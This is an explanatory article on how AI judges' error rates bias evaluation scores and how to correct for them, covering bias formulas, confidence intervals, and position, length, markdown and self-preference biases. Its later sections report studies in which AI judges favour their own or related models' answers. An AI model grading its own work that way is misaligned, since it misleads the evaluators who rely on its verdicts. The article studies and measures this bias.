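# AI models as noisy judges: how their errors bias evaluation scores and how to correct for them

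## What it means to treat an AI judge as a noisy labeller

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that grades work in place of a person. Most often the work is another model's output, such as an answer, a summary or a change to a computer program. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the judge an "autograder". *Best Practice* (2026) describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), the practice has also spread from computer science to the social sciences.

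AI judges pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call a source of labels that is sometimes wrong a noisy labeller. Medical screening tests make the same kinds of error, and some of the mathematics that evaluators now apply to AI judges comes from epidemiology. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, treat AI judging as a classical measurement-error problem, in which the verdict of interest is missing for most outputs and a cheaper, less accurate verdict stands in for it. On this view, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge errs and in which direction, but not how it reaches its verdicts.

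### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest format, the judge receives a question and an answer and labels the answer pass or fail. If the question has a correct answer, the evaluator can supply it as a reference answer, and the judge only has to check whether the two answers match. For open-ended work, the evaluator can supply a rubric, a written set of criteria that an answer must meet, and the judge may return a separate pass or fail for each criterion.

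Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, documents both variants in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test of expert knowledge and reasoning, a judge checks whether each answer matches the reference. On GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, the judge receives the task prompt, the answer and one criterion at a time. It doesn't receive the name of the model that wrote the answer or the source document, so the criterion has to include any fact from the document that the judge needs. An attempt succeeds only if every criterion passes, so the judge's error rate on a single criterion is a different quantity from its error rate on a whole answer.

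A second common format is preference, where the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Chen and colleagues convert preferences to 0/1 labels by writing 1 when the first answer wins and 0 when it loses. The average of these labels is the first model's win rate.

In the rating format, the judge places an answer on a scale. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 in use. Some evaluators ask for separate ratings of accuracy or coherence before an overall one. A cut-off ("4 or above is a pass") turns a rating into a pass or fail but discards the finer grades.

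A judge's inputs affect its errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately, but the incorrect answers in the prompt misled it. When the researchers first had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own, then included that solution in the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence about today's error rates, but they show that an error rate depends on the prompt and inputs as well as the model. If any of these changes, a previously measured rate may no longer hold.

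### Why judges replaced people

Before language models could grade answers, evaluators mostly chose between people and simple formulas. Expert graders could judge an answer as a whole, but Gu and colleagues point out that they are expensive, hard to scale and can be inconsistent. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing. They count the words an output shares with a reference text, which works tolerably for some translations and summaries but badly for stories or instructions, where a good answer may share few words with the reference.

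Chatbots made the gap hard to ignore, because most of what people ask them has no single right answer. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tested whether a strong model could replace it. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to coding, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The Arena gathered around 30,000 votes in a month.

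The method became popular because GPT-4 agreed with the human experts about as often as they agreed with one another. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, compared with 81% among the experts. But dropping ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts, including those in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts, where random voting would give 33%. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted on close calls.

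Grading with AI judges was routine by late 2026. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing language models, combines nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis, AI judges do all or part of the grading in five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight. Automatic tests and programmatic checks grade the other four.

A published score on such an index depends partly on the choice of judge. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three evaluations with a single newer model. Most scores on the index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The company attributed a slight general rise in scores to better grading, but the same release also updated another benchmark, which may explain some of the changes. It chose the new judge for "strong agreement with human judgment" but gave no error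 rates in the announcement. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the judge's remaining errors raise or lower a score, or by how much.

### True labels, judge labels and the two error rates

In principle, each output has two verdicts. The true label, y, is the verdict the evaluator wants to measure, usually a careful human verdict or a checkable answer. The judge label, z, is the AI judge's verdict. For both, 1 means a pass and 0 a fail. The true pass rate, θ (theta), is the share of outputs with y = 1. The raw score, p, is the share that the judge passes. Evaluators commonly publish p when they want to measure θ.

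True labels are expensive, so evaluators divide their data into two sets. The test set contains the outputs being evaluated, most of which have only a judge label. Evaluators use a smaller calibration set, in which every output has both a true label and a judge label, to measure the judge's errors. They need both sets because, as Chen and colleagues describe, the calibration set alone is too small to give a precise score, and the judge's labels alone give a biased one.

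A judge can err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The missed-pass rate, e1, is the chance that the judge fails an output that deserves a pass. Medicine uses the complement, 1 − e1, under the name sensitivity.
- The false-pass rate, e0, is the chance that the judge passes an output that deserves a fail. Its complement, 1 − e0, is the specificity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulate a judge with e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.3, and it makes a convenient standing example because the two rates differ. It is a lenient judge. It rarely fails good work but passes almost a third of bad work. On a calibration set of 200 outputs, half of them deserving a pass, it would on average produce these counts:

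| | Judge passes (z = 1) | Judge fails (z = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves a pass (y = 1) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Deserves a fail (y = 0) | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Reading along the rows gives the rates: 10 of 100 for e1 and 30 of 100 for e0.

A single number, Youden's J, sums up how much the labels reveal about the truth:

J = 1 − e1 − e0

For the lenient judge, J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. This is also the gap between its two pass rates, since it passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0 the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its labels carry no information. Liu and Chen (2018), who study how to score forecasts when the true outcome is unavailable, prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that a noisy label is independent of the truth if and only if e1 + e0 = 1. A judge that tosses a coin meets this condition,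 with both rates at 0.5. So does a judge that passes everything, with e1 = 0 and e0 = 1, and it gives every model a perfect score. A negative J means that the judge passes bad outputs more often than good ones, and reversing its labels would make J positive.

This section takes its notation from Liu and Chen, with e1 and e0 for the error rates, y for the truth and z for the noisy label. Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead write q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity, so q1 = 1 − e1, q0 = 1 − e0, and J becomes q1 + q0 − 1. Lee and colleagues also use z for the human label and ẑ for the judge's label.

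The early MT-Bench study reported the share of outputs on which judge and human agree. That share depends on how many of the outputs deserve a pass, as well as on the judge. In the table, where half the outputs deserve a pass, the lenient judge agrees with the true label on 160 of 200, or 80%. The same judge would agree on 88% if 90% of the outputs deserved a pass, and on 72% if only 10% did. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A strict judge with the error rates reversed, e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0.1, would also agree on 80% of the outputs in the table, but it would wrongly fail three outputs for every one it wrongly passed.

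### Random and systematic error

Some of the error in a judge's score is random and shrinks as the test set grows. The lenient judge passes about 30 of every 100 outputs that deserve a fail, but it might pass 26 in one batch and 34 in the next. With 10,000 such outputs, the share it passes will nearly always lie between 29% and 31%.

It settles at 30%, however, not at zero. The remainder is systematic error, which extra judge-labelled data cannot remove. Each false pass raises the score and each missed pass lowers it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when they are equally numerous. In the table there are 30 false passes and 10 missed ones, so the judge counts 120 passes instead of the true 100. A test set a thousand times larger would estimate the same wrong share far more precisely.

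Similarly, running the judge several times on each output averages out the variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Zheng and colleagues found many math questions on which GPT-4 repeated the exact error in the answer it was grading, even when told to solve the problem first. Running that prompt more times would mostly repeat the error.

AI judges also make systematic errors on rating scales. Chen and colleagues note that language models tend to avoid extreme categories. Lee and colleagues simulated such a judge on 1,000 conference papers with six possible recommendations, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Each of the two end categories truly contained 50 papers, but the judge placed on average about 40 in the lowest and 43 in the highest. It labelled about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250. To describe this pattern, an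 evaluator needs the probability of each judge rating for each true rating, rather than just two error rates. Six categories require 30 separate rates, and enough calibration examples in each category to estimate them.

Even in the pass-or-fail case, e1 and e0 are averages over many outputs. The rates can differ between groups of outputs, for instance when a judge favours answers from its own model family or the answer it sees first.

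### What stands behind the true label

In most evaluations, the "true" label is not purely a matter of fact. A mathematics question with a known answer has a factually correct label, barring mistakes in the answer key, but the label for how helpful a chatbot's reply is records somebody's opinion. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, although in practice human labellers often disagree.

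Human verdicts can also change on reflection. When an expert's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of this may be deference to a fluent explanation, but some is probably real correction. In those cases, a calibration set would record human error as judge error.

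Ready-made labels can also be too coarse. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of star ratings in customer reviews, which researchers often use as the target when they evaluate summaries of opinion. A review may praise one feature of a product and complain about another, but a single rating doesn't record the difference. A judge could read such a review correctly and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the rating.

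The error rates e1 and e0 therefore measure how often a judge disagrees with a chosen standard. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and the resulting error rates depend on who made those judgements and what instructions they had. If the lenient judge's e0 is 0.3 when measured against crowd workers, it could be higher or lower against a panel of specialists, even though the judge has not changed.

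## How judge errors shift a score

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as a true label, a judge's expected raw score depends only on the true pass rate θ, the missed-pass rate e1 and the false-pass rate e0. The formula that connects them shows why a raw score can be too high for one system and too low for another.

### The bias formula

The outputs that a judge passes are of two kinds. Some deserve it. Good outputs make up a share θ of the test set, and the judge passes 1 − e1 of them, so correct passes make up θ(1 − e1) of all outputs. The rest are mistakes. Bad outputs make up a share 1 − θ, and the judge passes e0 of them, which adds (1 − θ)e0. The expected raw score is the sum:

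p = θ(1 − e1) + (1 − θ)e0

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives a simpler form:

p = θ − θe1 + e0 − θe0 = (1 − e1 − e0)θ + e0 = Jθ + e0

The expected raw score is therefore a linear function of the true pass rate θ, with slope equal to Youden's J and intercept e0. For the lenient judge, with e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.3, the line is p = 0.6θ + 0.3. On average, this judge gives a score of 0.30 to a system that gets everything wrong and 0.90 to a flawless one.

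Subtracting θ from p gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)e0 − θe1

The first term is the share of outputs that are false passes and the second is the share that are missed passes. The two are equal at one true pass rate, the crossover point:

θ* = e0 / (e0 + e1)

Below the crossover, false passes outnumber missed ones and the raw score is too high. Above it, the raw score is too low. The bias also equals (e0 + e1)(θ* − θ), so it grows in proportion to the distance from the crossover. The lenient judge's crossover is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75:

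| True pass rate θ | False passes | Missed passes | Expected raw score p | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

Even a lenient judge underrates a strong system, because a strong system produces few bad outputs for the judge to pass by mistake. A strict judge with the two rates reversed (e1 = 0.3, e0 = 0.1) has its crossover at 0.25, so it underrates most systems. It would give the system in the first row 0.40, compared with 0.60 from the lenient judge. A team that switched from the strict judge to the lenient one between two reports would record a 20-point gain for a system that had not changed.

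Recent measurements show how large the bias can be on a hard task. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three models to judge software patches that 35 AI agents had written for 250 real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The judges saw the issue and the patch, and the true label came from running the project's tests. The table gives the median error rates across the agents, with J, the crossover and the raw score that follow from them:

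| Judge | e0 | e1 | J | Crossover | Raw score if θ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.096 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.660 | 0.131 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The agents' true success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. At the median error rates, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini would overrate all of them. The median rates describe only a typical agent, since false-pass rates varied widely between agents.

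### Why gaps between systems shrink

Suppose that a judge has the same two error rates on systems A and B. Each raw score then contains the same e0, which disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

p_A − p_B = (Jθ_A + e0) − (Jθ_B + e0) = J(θ_A − θ_B)

The expected raw gap is the true gap multiplied by J. If A truly passes 90% of the time and B 70%, the lenient judge passes them 84% and 72% of the time, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. As long as J is positive, the better system still scores higher on average. Li traces the result to work on misclassification from 1954. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe the judge as a "linear filter" and recommend choosing judges by J when comparing models.

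The ranking results in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) fit this pattern. Thirteen judge models graded trivia answers from nine other models. Mistral 7B, a small model, was a mediocre judge of individual answers, scoring 66 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, against 96 for the human graders. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. However, the nine ranged from small models to GPT-4 Turbo, and judge errors can shrink such wide gaps considerably without changing the ranking.

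Narrow gaps are harder to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for two judges grading two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and its estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. At J = 0.3, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 1.5, which sampling noise can easily hide or reverse. Even with the lenient judge, an evaluator who tests A and B on separate samples needs about three times as many items to detect the gap of 0.12 as to detect the true gap of 0.20 with perfect labels.

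An overall J can also understate the shrinkage, because some items are harder to judge than others and only the items on which two systems' true results differ contribute to the gap between them. Li proves that if the judge is equally accurate on the items where only system A succeeds and the items where only the other system succeeds, the shrinkage factor is the judge's J on the items where the results differ. In a second dataset, of expert-labelled web-browsing tasks, Li found a J of 0.55 on tasks where two agents' results differed and 0.67 on tasks where they matched. Mistakes in the expert labels may explain part of this difference.

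All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on A and B. If the rates differ, the e0 terms no longer cancel and the ranking can reverse.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

Evaluators often report a raw score with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated evaluations. The usual interval for a test set of n items is

raw score ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

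The margin covers only random error. It shrinks as n grows, but the interval stays centred on p instead of θ.

More data can therefore make the interval less reliable. For example, the lenient judge scores a system with a true pass rate of 0.70 at 0.72 on average. With 100 items, the margin is about 9 points and the interval contains the true rate about 93% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. With 1,000 items, the margin falls to about 3 points and coverage to about 71%. With 10,000 items, the margin is under 1 point and the interval contains the true rate less than 1% of the time.

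Lee and colleagues used the lenient judge's error rates to simulate how often the interval around the raw score contains the true pass rate. They varied the true rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and simulated 10,000 evaluations at each value, each with 1,000 test items. The interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. According to the formula, these exceptions are near the crossover at 0.75, where the bias is smaller than the margin of error. At a true rate of 0.50, a typical interval would run from 0.57 to 0.63.

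Comparisons between A and B are more reliable than individual scores, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for both. If their true scores are equal, the expected gap between their raw scores is zero, so a standard significance test produces false positives at no more than its nominal rate. If their true scores differ, a confidence interval for the gap is centred on J times the true difference, so in a large enough evaluation it would correctly exclude zero but also exclude the true difference.

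### High agreement does not guarantee a small bias

The bias in a judge's raw score is the share of outputs it wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. Its disagreement rate with people is the sum of the two shares. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs could therefore have a raw score anywhere from 10 points too low to 10 points too high.

In one case from Collot and colleagues, a judge checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, and 83 had them. (The formulas work the same way with "violation" in place of "pass".) The judge caught 47 violations, missed 36 and flagged 69 harmless responses, so it agreed with the true labels 89.5% of the time. But it reported a violation rate of 11.6% when the true rate was 8.3%, an overstatement of 40%. The overstatement grows as violations become rarer. If the same error rates applied to a model that broke the policy in only 1% of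 responses, the judge would report about 8%, while its agreement with the true labels would rise to about 92%.

Collot and colleagues preferred a second judge for that task because its J was higher, 0.61 against 0.49, which means it preserves more of the difference between two models. However, it flagged 196 of the 1,000 responses, more than twice the true number, so its raw rate was further from the truth than the first judge's. A judge chosen for comparing models is therefore not necessarily the better one for reporting a single model's rate.

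*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, many errors and no bias. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, labelled 500 tweets as hateful or not. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, so about 27% of its labels were wrong. Yet its estimate of the share of hateful tweets, 43.0%, was exactly right. The errors cancelled because the true share was at the crossover for these error rates, 0.239 / (0.316 + 0.239) = 0.43. With the same error rates, its estimate would be 28% if 10% of the tweets were hateful, and 55% if 70% were.

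An evaluator who checked only the average would have approved Zephyr for use on collections where it fails badly. Comparing the judge's average with the human average on one labelled sample cannot distinguish an accurate judge from one whose errors happen to cancel out in that sample, so the evaluator has to look at the two error rates separately.

Thakur and colleagues found that the best-aligned judges' scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points on trivia questions where human graders almost always agreed. They also report differences of more than 10 points for judges with over 90% agreement. On a single set of answers, the bias cannot exceed the disagreement rate, which here is under 10%. The agreement figures are therefore presumably averages over the nine models, which can hide a large bias on one of them.

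Picking the annotator with the best accuracy score doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared models and prompts on text-labelling tasks and found, across all of them, no significant correlation between F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and the bias in the final result.

### Win rates and rating scales

Fiedler notes that the formula also holds for win rates if θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer model A, leaving ties aside. Then e1 is the chance that the judge picks B when people prefer A, and e0 is the chance that it picks A when people prefer B.

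If both error rates equal 0.2, the crossover is at 0.5 and the judge pulls every win rate towards an even split. A true win rate of 80% becomes 68%, and one of 20% becomes 32%. If the rates are unequal, the judge favours one side. With the lenient judge's rates, two evenly matched models would appear to split 60 to 40. Lee and colleagues checked win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the true labels, and found that the raw win rate was biased for all six.

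Ratings behave similarly if the judge's average rating rises in a straight line with the true rating. Suppose the judge gives outputs with a true rating of y an average rating of a + by. A system's average rating follows the same line, with a in the role of e0 and b in the role of J. The crossover is at a / (1 − b). With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, a system with a true average of 4.5 receives 3.75, one with a true average of 2 receives 2.5, and only a system with a true average of 3 receives the right score. If the relation isn't a straight line, the bias depends on the whole distribution of true ratings, so two systems with the same true average can receive different scores.

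A judge that tends to avoid extreme ratings has a slope below 1. Judges also differ in severity, which moves every rating up or down. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged.

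Scoring each essay several times made the judges' scores more stable but no more accurate. Severity also changed between model versions. The average score moved in all five pairs of older and newer models that Sunkavalli compared, by as much as 133 points. If a school upgraded its judge between two exam years, its average score could fall by that much even if the students' writing hadn't changed.

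## Errors that depend on the author or the presentation

The formulas above assume that a judge's two error rates are the same for all outputs. If a rate depends on which system wrote the output or on how it is presented, the error is differential. Suppose the lenient judge's false-pass rate of 0.3 is an average of 0.2 on answers in plain prose and 0.4 on answers with headings and bullet points. If two systems each produce answers that deserve to pass half the time, the one that writes plain prose would score 0.55 on average and the one that uses headings and bullet points would score 0.65, with the whole gap due to formatting.

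An evaluator with true labels can look for differential error by measuring e1 and e0 separately for each author or format. Without true labels, the evaluator can change one feature that shouldn't matter, keep the content fixed and check whether the verdict changes. This takes less work than labeling, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right.

### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two answers, their order can change which one it picks. This effect can be measured by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts across both orders. Swapping the answers changed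 the winner in 55.4% of pairs, with rates from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Two mechanisms could produce these reversals. A judge may prefer one answer for its content, but inconsistently, choosing it with probability c each time. Its two verdicts then conflict with probability 2c(1 − c), which never exceeds 50%. Or it may ignore the content and pick whichever answer comes first with probability f. Its verdicts then conflict whenever it picks the same position twice, with probability f² + (1 − f)², which is never below 50%. Gemma's reversal rate is too high for an inconsistent preference alone and would correspond to f = 0.88 if position were the only influence. The rates for Qwen and Llama are below 50%, so either mechanism could have contributed to their reversals.

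Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. When both answers were identical, the judges showed almost no preference for either position, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. However, identical answers are an easy test because a judge can detect the match and declare a tie, which Zheng and colleagues found judges could already do in 2023. On real pairs from MT-Bench, order still affected Soumik's judges. Under a rule that recorded a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs with a plain prompt and 12.5% with a more detailed one. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer reversals.

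This rule is the usual remedy for order effects. It prevents a judge that always picks the first answer from helping either side. If a tie counts as half a win, the average win rate equals the expected win rate when the answers are shown in random order.

Swapping can still make individual labels less accurate. In LLMBar, a benchmark of adversarial pairs, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially appealing features, so a tie is always wrong. When the judge's verdict changes with the order, swapping records a tie, whereas a single verdict in random order would be right half the time. Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs, by between 1.5 and 11 points.

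### Length and formatting

Long answers are often more thorough, but a judge that uses length as a sign of quality will overrate padded answers. Formatting can also mislead a judge. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance on auditing judges describes a halo effect, in which polished writing or clear formatting affects the scores for unrelated criteria.

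To test for these effects, an evaluator rewrites an answer so that only its length or format changes. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. Each bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the padded or formatted version, minus the share on which it preferred the other:

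| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also compared 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content. Llama and the two Gemini models still rewarded padding. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a margin of only six verdicts across 50 pairs, so it is weak evidence of a preference for concise answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repetitive lists and found that GPT-4 was much less likely than other models to favour the padded versions.

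A preference for markdown is an error only if the people whose verdicts define the true label don't share it. Two human annotators compared 30 of the pairs and preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o on 53%. The sample is small, but the four judges' rates are at least 16 points above the human average. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. That removes the effect of markdown, but it is unsuitable when the evaluator wants to measure layout too.

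### Preferring one's own answers

Zheng and colleagues used the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. But a strong model often does write the better answer, so a high rate may reflect quality rather than bias. Researchers disagree about how much preference remains after accounting for quality.

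The main proposed mechanism is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to any text and tends to assign a high one to text like its own. If a judge also gives predictable text higher scores, it will favor its own style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned the average token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in their own family. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. They don't treat this as proof of cause, since some other property could make the text both more predictable and more highly rated.

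One way to separate bias from quality is to compare the judge with people. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured self-preference on pairs of chatbot answers already labelled with human preferences. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings in a regression that estimates how much extra credit a judge gives its own outputs. They warn that this method assumes people and judges have the same taste for things like length. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes them, its preference for length may be counted as self-preference. If it writes short answers, that preference may hide a real self-preference.

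On tasks with checkable answers, a judge's preference for its own answer can be tested without relying on taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They then checked the preferences on questions where only one of the two answers was correct. Strong models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one.

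Even the 86% doesn't establish a preference for the model's own work. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may fail to recognise a wrong solution from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference, on their definition, is the difference between the two results:

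self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

They applied this control to 16 models on nine datasets, reproducing the set-ups of four earlier studies. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured without it, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The remainder was larger for some strong models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average probability of 54%, which was 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. That estimate used only 20 questions, but the surplus was similar, at 19 points, on 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with only replacements that gave the same wrong answer or came from models of similar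 overall accuracy. This addresses the objection that a strong model's wrong answers may simply be more convincing than those of the models that replaced it.

This distinction matters when evaluators compare systems, because a general failure to recognise wrong answers raises the score of every system that gives them, while extra credit for the judge's own answers raises only the judge's score.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference using pairs of answers of equal quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from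 other models. A choice counted as self-preference only if the model picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model consistently picked a designated answer when other models had written both.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs of equal quality, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answer in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Judging ability didn't predict fairness. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points and only three were close to neutral.

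Two features of the design weaken these results as a measure of pure self-preference. First, the pairs may not be equal in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which answers counted as equal. In a human check on deliberately difficult cases, experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. Second, the baseline doesn't remove a preference for style, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. Either answer in a third-party pair can be the designated one, so the baseline measures how consistently the judge chooses, not which style it prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The study therefore gives good evidence that judges treat their own answers differently, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but weaker evidence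 that authorship is the reason.

Studies also differ on how self-preference changes with model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with those of independent "gold" judges and found less self-preference in larger Qwen2.5 models. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favoured themselves more often when they were wrong, and Roytburg and colleagues still found this trend after applying their control. These studies measure different things, and a large model may show little bias over all its answers because it is seldom wrong, yet still favour its own answers in the few cases where they are wrong.

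### Preferring related models

A judge can also favour models from its own family. Comparing the support that a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others confuses this bias with quality. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the difference in support correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look biased by 16 points and Yi, the weakest, look unbiased.

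Awuni and colleagues instead kept the author fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers are the same whoever judges them, so a difference between judges can't come from quality alone. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Qwen's difference was also 7.6 points. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and an average of 6.7. Controlling for quality with human verdicts on 248 of the pairs barely changed the estimated effect. The judges were all older open-weight models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer or proprietary judges.

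Judging each pair in both orders can hide this kind of preference. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie and adds nothing to the measured effect, even if the judge also favoured its own family. On pairs where the judges gave the same verdict in both orders, the average effect was 21.1 points, but this isn't a corrected estimate because the more consistent judges contributed more of those pairs.

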